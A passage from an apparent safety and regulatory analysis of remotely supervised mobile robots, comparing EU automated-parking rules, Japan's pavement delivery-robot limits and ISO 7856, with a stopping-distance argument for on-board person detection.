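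An AMR manufacturer could adopt the same test with a dummy hand or lower leg on the floor. If the robot still sets off, it needs either better sensors or a rule that someone on site checks before each such restart. Where the parking system relies on equipment outside the vehicle, such as fixed sensors in the garage, the European Commission also requires the manufacturer to ensure that the information from this equipment is available, compatible and secure. It would be prudent to apply the same requirement to a warehouse camera that a supervisor needs for a restart.

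#### Delivery robots in Japan

Japan's amended Road Traffic Act has allowed small remotely operated delivery robots on pavements since April 2023. They may travel at up to 6 km/h, the same limit that the EU sets for moving a stranded automated vehicle. They can be at most 120 cm long, 70 cm wide and 120 cm high. The company that uses them must notify the local public safety commission in advance.

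These limits reduce the harm that a robot can do, but they don't make a remote operator fast enough to prevent every collision. With the example's brakes and delays, the operator could stop a robot moving at 6 km/h in time only if somebody walking towards it was at least about 7.6 m away when the camera recorded them. On a pavement, people often appear from doorways or from behind parked cars at shorter distances. As in a warehouse, the robot therefore has to detect people by itself, whatever the operator can see.

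ISO 7856, published in June 2025, sets performance requirements and test procedures for remote support of low-speed automated vehicles (ISO, 2025). It covers support with steering, braking and manoeuvres during continuous operation, but not daily start-up and shutdown. An AMR manufacturer may find the test procedures useful, but the standard is written for automated driving systems, so following it would not by itself show that a supervisor's view satisfies section 3.2.4.
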